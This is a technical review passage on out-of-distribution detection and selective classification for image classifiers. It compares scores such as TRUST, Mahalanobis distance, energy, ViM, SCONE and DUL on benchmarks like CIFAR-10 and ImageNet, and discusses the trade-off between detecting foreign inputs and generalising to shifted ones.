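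Accuracy rose as coverage fell in nearly every row of the table, but the quality of the ranking varied widely. The ranking was good on CIFAR-10 and much worse on Camelyon17, the only test in the table with a clear covariate shift. The Camelyon17 training images came from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth. Even among the 20% of tissue images with the highest scores, the network misclassified 6.5%.

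Distribution shift can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking was worst on ImageNet, whose test images resemble the training data. The ImageNet network was a pretrained vision transformer, while the others in the table were convolutional networks. The experiment doesn't show whether the architecture, the pretraining or something else caused the difference.

The LogitNorm comparison is the most informative because it compares two scores on the same network. LogitNorm is a training method that reduces overconfidence by limiting the size of the logits. When images were ranked by the network's own confidence, accuracy was 98.53% on the top 80% and 99.38% on the top 60%. Ranking them by TRUST score raised these figures to 99.21% and 99.82%, which cut the error rate on the top 80% from 1.47% to 0.79%.

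The other comparisons are harder to interpret because the dropout baselines used separately trained networks with different accuracies. On Camelyon17, dropout did better than TRUST on the top 80% of images (87.77% against 85.86%) and worse on the top 20% (87.03% against 93.46%), but the dropout network was also more accurate overall.

ViM, an OOD detection score, and four versions of SIRC, which combines a confidence score with a second score, barely separated correct CIFAR-10 answers from wrong ones. Accuracy stayed between 91.3% and 92.7% across the coverage levels in the main table. Two of the SIRC versions use the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as their confidence score, and the MSP normally ranks CIFAR-10 answers well, so an implementation problem seems more likely than a failure of the method.

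The main table has no result for the MSP alone. Rabanser provides a rough substitute from a ResNet-18 with 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ranking inputs by MSP gave 98.1% accuracy on the top 80% and 98.7% on the top 60%. The MSP is much simpler than the TRUST score, yet it may achieve nearly all of the same improvement at 80% coverage. TRUST looks clearly better at 60%, but only a comparison on the same network could confirm this.

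Harikumar and Rana also restricted the classes in two datasets. For TinyImageNet, they kept only classes on which the network was at least 60% accurate. For ImageNet, they randomly chose 100 classes with accuracies between 80% and 90%. Their results may not hold for the full datasets, particularly for the hardest classes.

Accuracy also varied by class on CIFAR-10, with cats the hardest. The network could classify about 30% of the images almost without error using a single threshold, and about 52% using a separate threshold for each class. A developer would need labelled examples from every class to set these thresholds.

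Computing each score takes several seconds on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor. Harikumar and Rana consider this too slow for real-time use, but most of that time may be unnecessary, since 10 steps gave nearly the same ranking as 10,000 on CIFAR-10. They also report that the score works less well with smaller networks.

### What the low scores found

Harikumar and Rana judged by eye that the lowest-scoring CIFAR-10 images included rare poses and mislabelled pictures, while the highest-scoring ones were common views. They didn't report what share of the low-scoring images were mislabelled, or whether the same images would also have had a low MSP.

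The score uses the network's prediction, not the label in the dataset. Suppose a clear photograph of a cat is labelled "dog". If it is in the test set, the network may confidently predict "cat", and the photograph would get a high score despite its wrong label. If it is in the training set, the network may have learned to call this cat a dog, which could give it unusual features and lower its score. Low scores can therefore reveal some labelling mistakes but not others.

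To test the score under shift, Harikumar and Rana changed the brightness of CIFAR-10 test images, blurred them or added noise. They also used the SVHN house numbers as foreign data. They then compared the distribution of TRUST scores in each test set with that of the training images, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If $s$ and $s'$ are the scores of two random training images, and $t$ and $t'$ those of two random test images, then

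$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(s, s')] + \mathbb{E}[k(t, t')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(s, t)].$$

The function $k$ measures the similarity of two scores. It is typically 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If every training image scored 0.9, every test image scored 0.5, and $k(0.9, 0.5)$ were 0.2, MMD² would be $1 + 1 - 0.4 = 1.6$. MMD² is zero if the training and test scores have the same distribution.

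Accuracy fell roughly in line with the MMD as the images became more distorted. The MMD could therefore help a developer estimate the loss of accuracy without labels, though it requires a batch of test images. The SVHN result adds little, because no CIFAR-10 label is correct for a house number, so the network's accuracy is zero by definition.

A difference between training and test trust scores doesn't prove that the data have shifted. Even on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, the scores for some classes differed from those on the training images. The distributions overlapped well for aeroplanes but less well for cats, on which the network also made more mistakes. A set with many cats could therefore look shifted when it only contains more of a difficult class.

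Harikumar and Rana claim in their abstract that the score "reliably differentiates in-distribution from out-of-distribution samples". For single images, they support this with histograms of the scores for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but they give no detection AUROC in the text or tables of the paper or its supplement. SVHN's house numbers are also far-OOD for CIFAR-10, so even a good AUROC wouldn't show that the score can tell a rare aeroplane from a near-OOD image.

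### Two meanings of "typical"

A "typical" input can mean one from where the data are densest or one that resembles what random sampling usually produces. In high dimensions, these two kinds of input can lie in completely different regions.

A standard Gaussian distribution in 1,000 dimensions has independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its density is highest at the origin, but most samples lie about $\sqrt{1000}$, or 31.6, from it, because the squared distance is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates, each averaging 1. Nearly all samples lie between 29.5 and 33.7 from the origin.

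Samples from a 1000-dimensional standard Gaussian fall far from the densest point, the origin, because there is much more volume farther out. The density at a distance $r$ from the origin is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$, but the volume of a thin shell at that distance is proportional to $r^{999}$. Their product peaks near $r = 31.6$. The density at the origin is about $10^{217}$ times the density at that distance, yet samples practically never fall near the origin. The region that contains nearly all the samples is called the typical set.

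Generative models learn a probability density over images, which gives each image a likelihood. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found that several types of generative model trained on CIFAR-10 surprisingly gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. They later suggested typical sets as an explanation.

The Gaussian example shows how this can happen. If foreign inputs have the same centre but half the spread, they will lie about 15.8 from the origin, where the density of the familiar distribution is much higher than at 31.6. A detector that rejects inputs with low likelihood would accept almost all the foreign inputs and have an AUROC close to 0. House numbers may be similar, since they vary less than CIFAR-10 images but have a similar average.

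A detector could instead reject inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or low. This would catch the foreign inputs at 15.8, but not every unusual input. A point with one coordinate at 31.6 and the other 999 at zero has the same likelihood as a typical sample, even though a random sample would never look like it.

The same issue affects the TRUST score, which is highest for images closest to a mode. If the cluster has many dimensions, most of its members may lie some distance from its centre. An input much closer to the centre than any training image would be unusual but would get an excellent score. Comparing its score with those of the training images, rather than only with the ideal value of 1, would reveal this. The MMD makes such a comparison for whole test sets, since it increases whether the test scores are too low or too high relative to the training scores.

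### Combining confidence with atypicality

Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, argue that a model should report how unusual an input is as well as how confident the model is. They define the atypicality of an input as

$$a(x) = -\max_y \log P(X = x \mid Y = y).$$

An input is atypical if its density is low in every class. A penguin, for example, is an atypical bird. "Typical" here means high density, which differs from membership in a typical set.

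An input's atypicality, $a(x)$, can be estimated by fitting a Gaussian distribution to each class in a network's feature space, with the same covariance for every class. Apart from an additive constant, $a(x)$ is then half the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. This distance is already used for OOD detection, so a high value could indicate either a rare example from the training distribution or an input from outside it.

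Confidence and atypicality together give four combinations, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues illustrate with pictures in different styles.

| | Typical input | Atypical input |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | A golden retriever that resembles many training images | A toy hog, unlike any hog in the training set |
| Low confidence | A picture that could be labelled "hog" or "comic book" | An origami hog, unlike any hog in the training set |

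The two numbers can distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, which confidence alone can't do. But the toy and the origami hog are both hogs, so "hog" would be a correct label for either. A photograph of an animal that isn't in the list of classes could fall in the same two boxes, and any label the model gave it would be wrong.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues sorted test images into fifths by atypicality and measured the expected calibration error (ECE) in each. They compared unadjusted networks, networks with temperature scaling, and networks with a method that makes the temperature depend on atypicality and adds a correction for each class.

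| Data and network | Adjustment | Most typical fifth | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Least typical fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | None | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.078 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | One temperature | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Atypicality-aware | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | None | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.142 |
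| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | One temperature | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.073 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | Atypicality-aware | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.041 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | None | 0.007 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.257 | 0.371 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | One temperature | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.106 | 0.105 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | Atypicality-aware | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.105 | 0.109 |

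Nearly all of the calibration error on CIFAR-10 came from the least typical fifth of images. Scaling with a single temperature roughly halved the error there, but raised it from 0.003 to 0.009 for the most typical images, which needed almost no correction. The atypicality-aware method avoided this trade-off on CIFAR-10, but did no better than a single temperature on CIFAR-100.

The network was also less accurate on atypical images, which alone could explain their larger calibration error. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore compared images with similar confidence, and still found more overconfidence among the atypical ones. The results were similar when they measured atypicality by the distance to the nearest training examples, so the finding doesn't depend on the Gaussian model.

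Yuksekgonul and colleagues want models to be reliable on rare inputs too, because these may come from underrepresented groups. They were not trying to separate in-distribution inputs from out-of-distribution ones, and these test images came from familiar distributions. They tested their method on photographs of skin conditions from people with different skin tones. It reached an accuracy of 0.69 in its worst group, higher than the 0.63 that temperature scaling achieved in its best group. The class corrections must account for part of this difference, because changing the temperature alone never changes the predicted class.

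### What training reveals about an example

A network's behaviour during training can also show which examples are unusual. Rabanser's training-dynamics score uses checkpoints, copies of the network saved during training. For a new input, it counts the checkpoints that disagree with the final network, giving more weight to later disagreements:

$$g(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{k} a_t(x)$$

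$T$ is the number of checkpoints rather than a temperature, and $a_t$ is 1 if checkpoint $t$ gives a different answer from the final network and 0 otherwise. With ten checkpoints and $k = 2$, an input scores 0.05 if only the first two checkpoints differ from the final network, and 1.45 if only checkpoints 8 and 9 do. The model abstains if the score is too high, since late changes suggest that the network's answer never stabilised.

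On CIFAR-10, this score gave 98.4% accuracy at 80% coverage and 99.6% at 60%, close to the TRUST results, which came from a different network. It requires no changes to training apart from saving checkpoints. Ten checkpoints were enough when the model rejected no more than 30% to 50% of its inputs, so each answer took about ten times the computation of a single network. An ensemble of ten networks did about as well but took roughly ten times as much training.

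Checkpoints may disagree about a photograph because it is ambiguous, because it shows a rare view or because it belongs to no known class, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Checkpoints from one training run may also agree on an out-of-distribution image if they all make the same mistake. Rabanser found that the score could help separate CIFAR images from house numbers and from images altered to fool the network, but calls this evidence preliminary.

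Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, tried to distinguish different kinds of difficult training examples. They split the training data in half and trained a network on the first half until it classified every example correctly. They then trained it on only the second half and recorded when it permanently forgot the label of each example in the first half.

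The network forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones slowly. If someone labelled an ordinary cat "dog", the second half of the data will contain many similar cats with the correct label, which push the network to change its answer. A rare but correctly labelled cat may have no counterpart there, so nothing directly contradicts its label.

Maini and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and ranked the images by how soon the network forgot them. The AUROC for finding the changed labels was 0.94, compared with 0.58 to 0.90 for measures based only on the first round of training. They also varied the size of subgroups in CIFAR-100 from 32 to 500 images. The time taken to learn an image reflected how common its subgroup was, but the time taken to forget it hardly did, so using both measures gives more information than using either alone.

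Cleaning a dataset by removing the images that took longest to learn made the classifier worse, perhaps because many of them were rare but useful. Removing the images it forgot soonest instead could make it more accurate.

A network can also forget correctly labelled images early. In a test with only horses and aeroplanes, the network quickly forgot horses against the sky and aeroplanes against green backgrounds because it had relied on the background. Random label changes may be easier to find than real mistakes. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) notes that real mislabelling often depends on the class or the image, so a car is more likely to be labelled "truck" than "dog".

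### Rare, mislabelled or foreign

*Dissecting Sample Hardness* sorts difficult training examples into mislabelled, OOD or outlier, and atypical ones, which call for different responses. A developer should correct a wrong label, probably remove an image that doesn't belong in the dataset, and keep a rare but genuine example.

None of the scores has been shown to distinguish rare examples, mislabelled examples and foreign images from one another. The TRUST score, atypicality and disagreement between checkpoints can each be low or high for more than one of these kinds of input. Learning and forgetting times can help separate rare examples from mislabelled ones, but Maini and colleagues didn't test foreign images. Their method also needs labels and further training, so it can't score new inputs to a deployed model.

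A new input has no label yet, so it can't be mislabelled, but an unusual one may be either a rare example of familiar data or foreign. A score based only on the familiar data can't determine which. If a threshold flags 1% of familiar images and 80% of foreign ones, the probability that a flagged image is foreign still depends on how common foreign images are.

| Share of foreign images | Familiar images flagged per 10,000 inputs | Foreign images flagged per 10,000 inputs | Share of flagged images that are foreign |
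|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 80 | 45% |
| 20% | 80 | 1,600 | 95% |

An image with the same score is therefore probably familiar in one setting and almost certainly foreign in the other. A developer could improve the estimate by labelling a sample of flagged images or by collecting examples of the foreign inputs the model is likely to receive.

Sometimes even the training set can't show whether an input is rare or from outside the training distribution. If a breed of ape appears in one of every million pictures from a source, a training set of 50,000 pictures from that source has about a 95% chance of containing none. A picture of that breed would still come from the training distribution, and "ape" would still be the right label. But a score based on the training images has no examples of the breed to compare the picture with, just as it has none of an animal from outside the distribution,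 such as a meerkat.

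## Out-of-distribution detection and its conflict with generalisation

An OOD detector has to accept or reject every input, even if it has no examples of meerkats or of a breed of ape missing from the training data. Most detectors decide using a score from a trained classifier. They catch some kinds of images from outside the known classes far more often than others. Training a network to catch more of these images can make it less accurate on noisy pictures of the classes it knows.

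### Four detectors

The simplest detector rejects inputs with a low MSP, which ignores the overall level of the logits.

The energy score keeps that information. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ it is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k},$$

and a higher energy suggests a foreign input.

| Logits | MSP | Log-sum-exp | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0) | 0.9999 | 10.0 | −10.0 |
| (5, −5, −5) | 0.9999 | 5.0 | −5.0 |
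| (3.9, 3.9, 3.9) | 0.33 | 5.0 | −5.0 |

The first two inputs have the same softmax probabilities, because subtracting 5 from every logit doesn't change them, but their energies differ by 5. Energy therefore helps if a network gives unfamiliar images lower logits overall. Ordinary training doesn't require this, since the loss depends on the logits only through the softmax. The third row shows a weakness of the score, since an input whose probability is split evenly between three classes has the same energy as one that the network classifies with near certainty.

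Mahalanobis distance uses the features $f(x)$ instead of the logits. If $\mu_c$ is the mean of the training features in class $c$ and $\Sigma$ is their covariance around the class means, the squared distance to the nearest class is

$$M(x) = \min_c \,(f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c).$$

Because of the covariance, the same distance from the class mean gives a larger $M$ in directions where the training features vary less. Suppose their variance is 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another. An image 2 units from the class mean in the first direction has $M = 1$, while an image 1 unit away in the second has $M = 4$.

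ViM (virtual-logit matching), which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022, combines features and logits. It finds the directions in which the centred training features vary most, then measures the length $r(x)$ of the part of a new feature vector that lies outside those directions. This residual becomes the logit of an imaginary extra class:

$$p_{\text{virtual}}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha r(x)}}{e^{\alpha r(x)} + \sum_{k} e^{z_k}}.$$

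The constant $\alpha$ scales the extra logit so that its average over the training images equals the average of the largest real logit. If $\alpha r(x)$ is 8, the extra class gets a probability of 0.12 when the real logits are (10, 0, 0) and 0.95 when they are (5, −5, −5). A large residual and a high energy therefore both make an input score as more out-of-distribution.

### Results on OpenOOD

OpenOOD provides common datasets and code for comparing detectors. Its two ImageNet benchmarks use the same foreign images. The near-OOD images come from SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD images come from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. *RankOOD* (2025) lists results for several detectors on these sets. The figures appear to be FPR95, the percentage of foreign images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better.

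| Detector | SSB-hard | NINCO | Near-OOD average | Far-OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 66.0 | 43.7 | 54.8 | 35.4 |
| MSP with temperature scaling | 66.4 | 43.2 | 54.8 | 34.0 |
| ODIN | 73.5 | 60.0 | 66.8 | 34.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 83.7 | 74.6 | 79.1 | 61.7 |

ODIN changes the input slightly before applying temperature scaling. It did slightly better than the MSP on far-OOD images and much worse on near-OOD ones. Even the best detector in the table accepted more than half of the near-OOD images. Mahalanobis distance came last, although it had beaten the MSP in Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests.

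A detector's results also depend on the network. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) used OpenOOD to test 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their ImageNet training. The kind of out-of-distribution image explained 34% of the variance in AUROC, and the particular pairing of network and detector explained another 21%. SCALE, which rescales a network's internal activations, had the best average rank, but only 5.15 out of 21. SCALE and several other detectors did best or nearly best on the standard ResNet-50, probably because researchers had developed them on it.

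High far-OOD scores can be misleading too, because a detector could do well on the far-OOD sets in *OpenOOD* by reacting only to their different style. The comparisons may also favour detectors with adjustable settings, because researchers can tune those settings on a validation set that contains OOD images.

Mistakes in a benchmark can make a detector look worse than chance. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test on scanned documents in which a detector had an AUROC of 0.326. The supposedly out-of-distribution class, memos, had been in the training data. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the same detector reached 0.911. An audit of 24 standard pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution datasets flagged only one for this fault, and Balachandran attributes that flag to the pair's difficulty.

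### Unusual features and uncertain labels

Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an input's features are, and maximum softmax probability measures how uncertain the network is about the label. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution. Li and colleagues argue that this mismatch causes errors that a better scoring formula can't remove.

Out-of-distribution detection can fail because a classifier never learns the features that separate foreign inputs from familiar ones. One network trained to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate on those classes, but it gave dogs much the same features as cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

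To look for the same problem in larger networks, they took features from two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. They then trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled features from both familiar and foreign images. The foreign images came from Textures, iNaturalist and the dataset introduced in *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), which contains photographs of classes outside ImageNet's usual thousand. Even with these labels, the oracle couldn't fully separate the harder foreign images from the familiar ones.

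The oracle's remaining error may be reducible, although Li and colleagues call it irreducible. A non-linear classifier might separate the same features better, and a detector could also use earlier layers of the network. GRAM, which compares feature statistics across many layers, was among the most consistent detectors in tests by Krumpl and colleagues.

The other problem for feature-based detectors is that only a few directions may separate foreign inputs from familiar ones. Suppose the features have 1,000 independent directions, each with a variance of 1, and foreign inputs differ only by a shift of 3 in one of them. A familiar input's squared distance from the mean averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. The shift adds only 9 to that average. A detector based on squared distance has an AUROC of about 0.56 if it uses all the directions, but 0.97 if it uses only the shifted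 one.

Li and colleagues found the same effect in real networks. They used both familiar and foreign images to find the main directions of variation, then kept the number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) that gave Mahalanobis distance the best AUROC. This improved the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know what foreign inputs to expect can't choose the directions in advance.

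Detectors based on logits make different mistakes. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a network should be uncertain about them. The AUROC for distinguishing these in-distribution images from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. By contrast, networks were often confident about the "striped" images in Textures, and every logit-based detector performed close to chance on them. A small network trained on cars and trucks also classified dogs as trucks with high confidence.

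ViM combines the two kinds of information, but this doesn't reliably avoid these problems. It worked well on Textures, but on the vision transformers it was no better than Mahalanobis distance at detecting ImageNet-OOD, and sometimes worse.

A detector's score can be useful evidence even if it measures something other than how unfamiliar an input is. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), detectors for networks trained on CIFAR-10 separated several kinds of unusual input from familiar images with a high AUROC. But the scores for the different kinds overlapped heavily, so they were little help in identifying what was unusual about an input.

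Balachandran supports part of the critique with a different kind of feature, based on how a network's output changes when parts of it are switched off. Across 19 settings without the benchmark fault, a classifier given labelled foreign examples reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. The features therefore contained the information needed to identify foreign inputs, but those detectors failed to locate it.

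### Ensembles, outlier exposure and scale

Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies, ensembles and Bayesian methods. These estimate epistemic uncertainty, which should shrink as the training set grows, but OOD inputs still exist however much in-distribution data a developer collects. Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian linear classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks on fixed ResNet-18 features, and found that with more training data its OOD detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary classifier.

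This is weaker evidence against deep ensembles, because enough data can determine the weights of a linear classifier, but separately trained flexible networks could still disagree on out-of-distribution images however much in-distribution data they are trained on.

Outlier exposure trains the network on foreign images as well. Besides learning the familiar labels, the network learns to give every class the same probability on an outlier. If $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $u$ gives probability $1/K$ to each class and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, training minimises

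$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[\ell(p(x), y)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\ell(p(x'), u)\big].$$

Li and colleagues applied this to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. It improved the detection of most foreign datasets but not of handwritten digits, which looked very different from the outliers used in training. It also reduced accuracy on familiar images and lowered accuracy on shifted images of the known classes by more than 10%.

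Adding an explicit class for foreign inputs had a similar limitation. A network learned to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as foreign but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Detection improved slowly with scale. At the usual threshold, the MSP of a ResNet-50 accepted 77% of the images in ImageNet-OOD, and that of a much larger vision transformer pretrained on internet images accepted 56%. The oracle's error was still over 5% for the larger model. Some models improved suddenly after pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, but that version included the classes that the test counted as out-of-distribution.

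### Why generalisation and detection can conflict

A classifier generalises by ignoring changes that don't affect the label. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020 version) gives a simple example. Inputs have two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label depends only on the sign of $x_1$, apart from a little noise. The best classifier ignores $x_2$, so it treats the input (1, 1000) exactly like (1, 0).

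That is right if $x_2$ is the brightness of a photograph, but wrong if a large $x_2$ means the photograph shows an unknown kind of animal. The training data can't show which applies, because they contain no large values of $x_2$. A detector that uses only the classifier's output will miss the change, while one that uses both inputs will flag it in either case.

Detectors often flag harmless changes. In *ImageNet-OOD*, every detector tested reacted to corrupted photographs of known classes. On average, the detectors scored these photographs as more OOD than photographs of new classes. If a test counts both groups as OOD, a detector gets credit for rejecting a blurred photograph of an ape that the classifier may have labelled correctly.

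In one of their language tests, Li and colleagues used a BART language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With a threshold on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs, the detector also accepted 96% of pairs from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions. They count this as a detection failure. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so someone who wants the model to generalise would want it to answer these pairs.

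Some covariate shifts are harmful, though. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some changes make the task ill-posed even though the labels stay the same. A detector should flag a scan that is too degraded for anyone to diagnose, for example. The survey by Yang and colleagues allows for this by defining OOD inputs as those that a model can't generalise to or that its developer doesn't want it to generalise to. Another option is to reward a detector for rejecting a shifted image only if the classifier gets that image wrong. This puts errors and foreign inputs in one test.

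### Full-spectrum detection

Full-spectrum detection treats shifted images of known classes as familiar and images of new classes as foreign. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) built three benchmarks for it. In one, the classifier is trained on handwritten digits from MNIST, so house numbers and digits from another handwriting collection count as familiar, while letters and clothes are near-OOD. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the house numbers would be far-OOD. Another benchmark uses chest X-rays from one source for training, X-rays from other hospitals as shifted images, and bone X-rays and CT scans as near-OOD images.

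On the digits, the energy score failed completely. At the chosen threshold, it accepted all the groups of images, including the far-OOD ones.

Their alternative, SEM, tries to remove the effect of style. It assumes that an image's features consist of a semantic part $x_s$ and a style part $x_n$ that are independent of each other, so that $p(x) = p(x_s)\,p(x_n)$. The score is then

$$\mathrm{SEM}(x) = \log p(x_s) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n).$$

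The method estimates $p(x)$ from the network's final features. It estimates $p(x_n)$ from the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the first layer, which mostly reflect style. The following example uses made-up numbers to show how the subtraction works.

| Image | $\log p(x)$ | $\log p(x_n)$ | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ape | −20 | −8 | −12 |
| Blurred ape | −30 | −18 | −12 |
| Clear meerkat | −30 | −8 | −22 |

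The blurred ape and the meerkat are equally improbable overall, but only the ape's low probability comes from its style. SEM therefore accepts the ape and can reject the meerkat. Yang and colleagues report that SEM did much better than earlier detectors on their benchmarks.

The independence assumption is a weak point because style and class aren't independent if, for example, most of the training pictures of bears include snow. An unusual style also raises the SEM score, since it makes $\log p(x_n)$ more negative. A blurred meerkat could therefore be accepted as in-distribution if the method overestimates how much the blur contributes to its strangeness.

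### SCONE

Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, train one network for both tasks using unlabelled images from the place where it will operate. They call these wild data and model them as a mixture:

$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1 - \pi_c - \pi_s)\,P_{\text{familiar}} + \pi_c\,P_{\text{shifted}} + \pi_s\,P_{\text{new}}.$$

Here, $\pi_c$ is the share of wild images that are shifted images of known classes, and $\pi_s$ is the share that come from new classes. During training, the wild images have no labels showing which group they belong to.

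An earlier method, WOODS, trains a model to assign positive energy, which marks an image as foreign, to as many wild images as possible. Two constraints require the model to keep accepting the familiar training images and classifying them accurately. The wild data include shifted images, so WOODS tends to raise their energy too. This lowers their logits and makes the class probabilities more even, which can cause errors.

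SCONE adds a margin by requiring familiar images to have an energy below a negative number $\eta$, instead of just below zero. Shifted images lie close to familiar ones in feature space, so their energy falls too and their correct class gets a higher logit.

Bai and colleagues explain the effect with a two-class model whose logits are $g/2$ and $-g/2$. It predicts the first class if $g$ is positive, and its energy is $-\log(e^{g/2} + e^{-g/2})$. Suppose a shift can change $g$ by at most 4. If $\eta$ is −2.02, every familiar image must have a $g$ greater than 4 or less than −4. Shifting a correctly classified image then can't change the sign of $g$, so the prediction stays correct.

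This argument covers only generalisation. In the two-class model, the energy is never higher than $-\log 2$, or about −0.69, so a detector that rejects positive energies would accept every input. Evidence that SCONE also detects new classes has to come from experiments.

In one of these, the familiar images were handwritten digits, the shifted ones were corrupted digits, and the new classes were types of clothing. The wild data was 30% corrupted digits and 40% clothing.

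| Method | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on corrupted digits | Clothes accepted (FPR95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOODS | 97.88% | 88.10% | 0.194% |
| SCONE | 97.79% | 96.51% | 0.017% |

On shifted CIFAR-10 images, SCONE raised accuracy from 52.76% to 84.69%. But the wild data in these experiments contained the kinds of shift and new class that the network was later tested on. A developer can collect such data only by running a model in the setting where it will be used, either before or after deployment.

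### The cost of training on outliers

In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) compared accuracy and detection for methods that train on outliers. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, used a reduced version of ImageNet as the outliers, and measured accuracy on test images with added Gaussian noise. For detection, they averaged FPR95 over six foreign datasets.

| Method | Outliers in training | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, noisy images | Foreign images accepted |
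|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | No | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| Energy | No | 96.1% | 87.4% | 32.5% |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| Energy, fine-tuned | Yes | 96.1% | 79.0% | 3.6% |
| WOODS | Yes | 96.0% | 80.1% | 7.1% |
| SCONE | Yes | 96.0% | 78.8% | 7.0% |
| DUL | Yes | 96.0% | 88.0% | 5.9% |

Outlier exposure cut the share of accepted foreign images from 42% to 7%, but it also lowered accuracy on noisy images by almost 15 points. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, so a developer who tested only those would miss the drop. SCONE did no better than WOODS here, probably because the added training data contained only outliers and no shifted images of known classes.

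Varying the weight of the outlier penalty shows how the trade-off develops. These results are for the fine-tuned energy method in a separate experiment.

| Weight of the penalty | Error on noisy images | Foreign images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 20.6% |
| 0.0001 | 9.5% | 14.7% |
| 0.001 | 10.3% | 13.5% |
| 0.01 | 16.4% | 8.2% |
| 0.1 | 24.4% | 6.1% |

The smallest penalty improved detection without reducing accuracy. Each later improvement came with a larger loss of accuracy. Increasing the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the share of accepted foreign images by 2 points but raised the error by 8 points.

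Zhang and colleagues explain the conflict with a lower bound on the error under covariate shift:

$$\mathrm{Error}_{\text{shifted}} \;\ge\; C - \sqrt{2}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} - \log K\big]^{1/2} - 2d.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ is the penalty from outlier exposure. Its minimum is $\log K$, reached when the network assigns equal probability to all $K$ classes. The lower the penalty on new classes, the smaller the middle term and the higher the lower bound, up to $C - 2d$. Here $d$ measures how differently classifiers can behave on shifted images and on new classes. If the network barely distinguishes the two groups, $d$ is small, and making the network uncertain about one group makes it uncertain about the other.

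If $d$ is large, the bound is uninformative. Zhang and colleagues argue that $d$ is usually limited because some new classes resemble known ones, but they don't give a value for $C$ that would show when the bound matters. The theorem also defines error as cross-entropy loss, not the share of wrong answers. If a network gives the correct one of ten classes a probability of 0.4 and divides the rest equally, its answer is right but its loss is 0.92, compared with 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. The theorem therefore explains a loss of confidence but not the loss of accuracy found in experiments.

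Their method, DUL, separates these two effects by having the network output a distribution over possible class probabilities. For the ape-or-bear classifier, this could be a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 90 and 10 or one with parameters 9 and 1. Both give "ape" an average probability of 0.9, but the standard deviation is 0.03 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. DUL trains the network to widen this spread on outliers while keeping the average prediction, and therefore its confidence, the same. The spread then serves as the detection score.

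Of the methods trained on outliers, only DUL kept its accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images. However, neither Zhang and colleagues' main measures nor those defined for SCONE count how many shifted images the detector rejects. A network could label 88% of noisy images correctly while its detector rejects most of them, a problem that full-spectrum tests would reveal.

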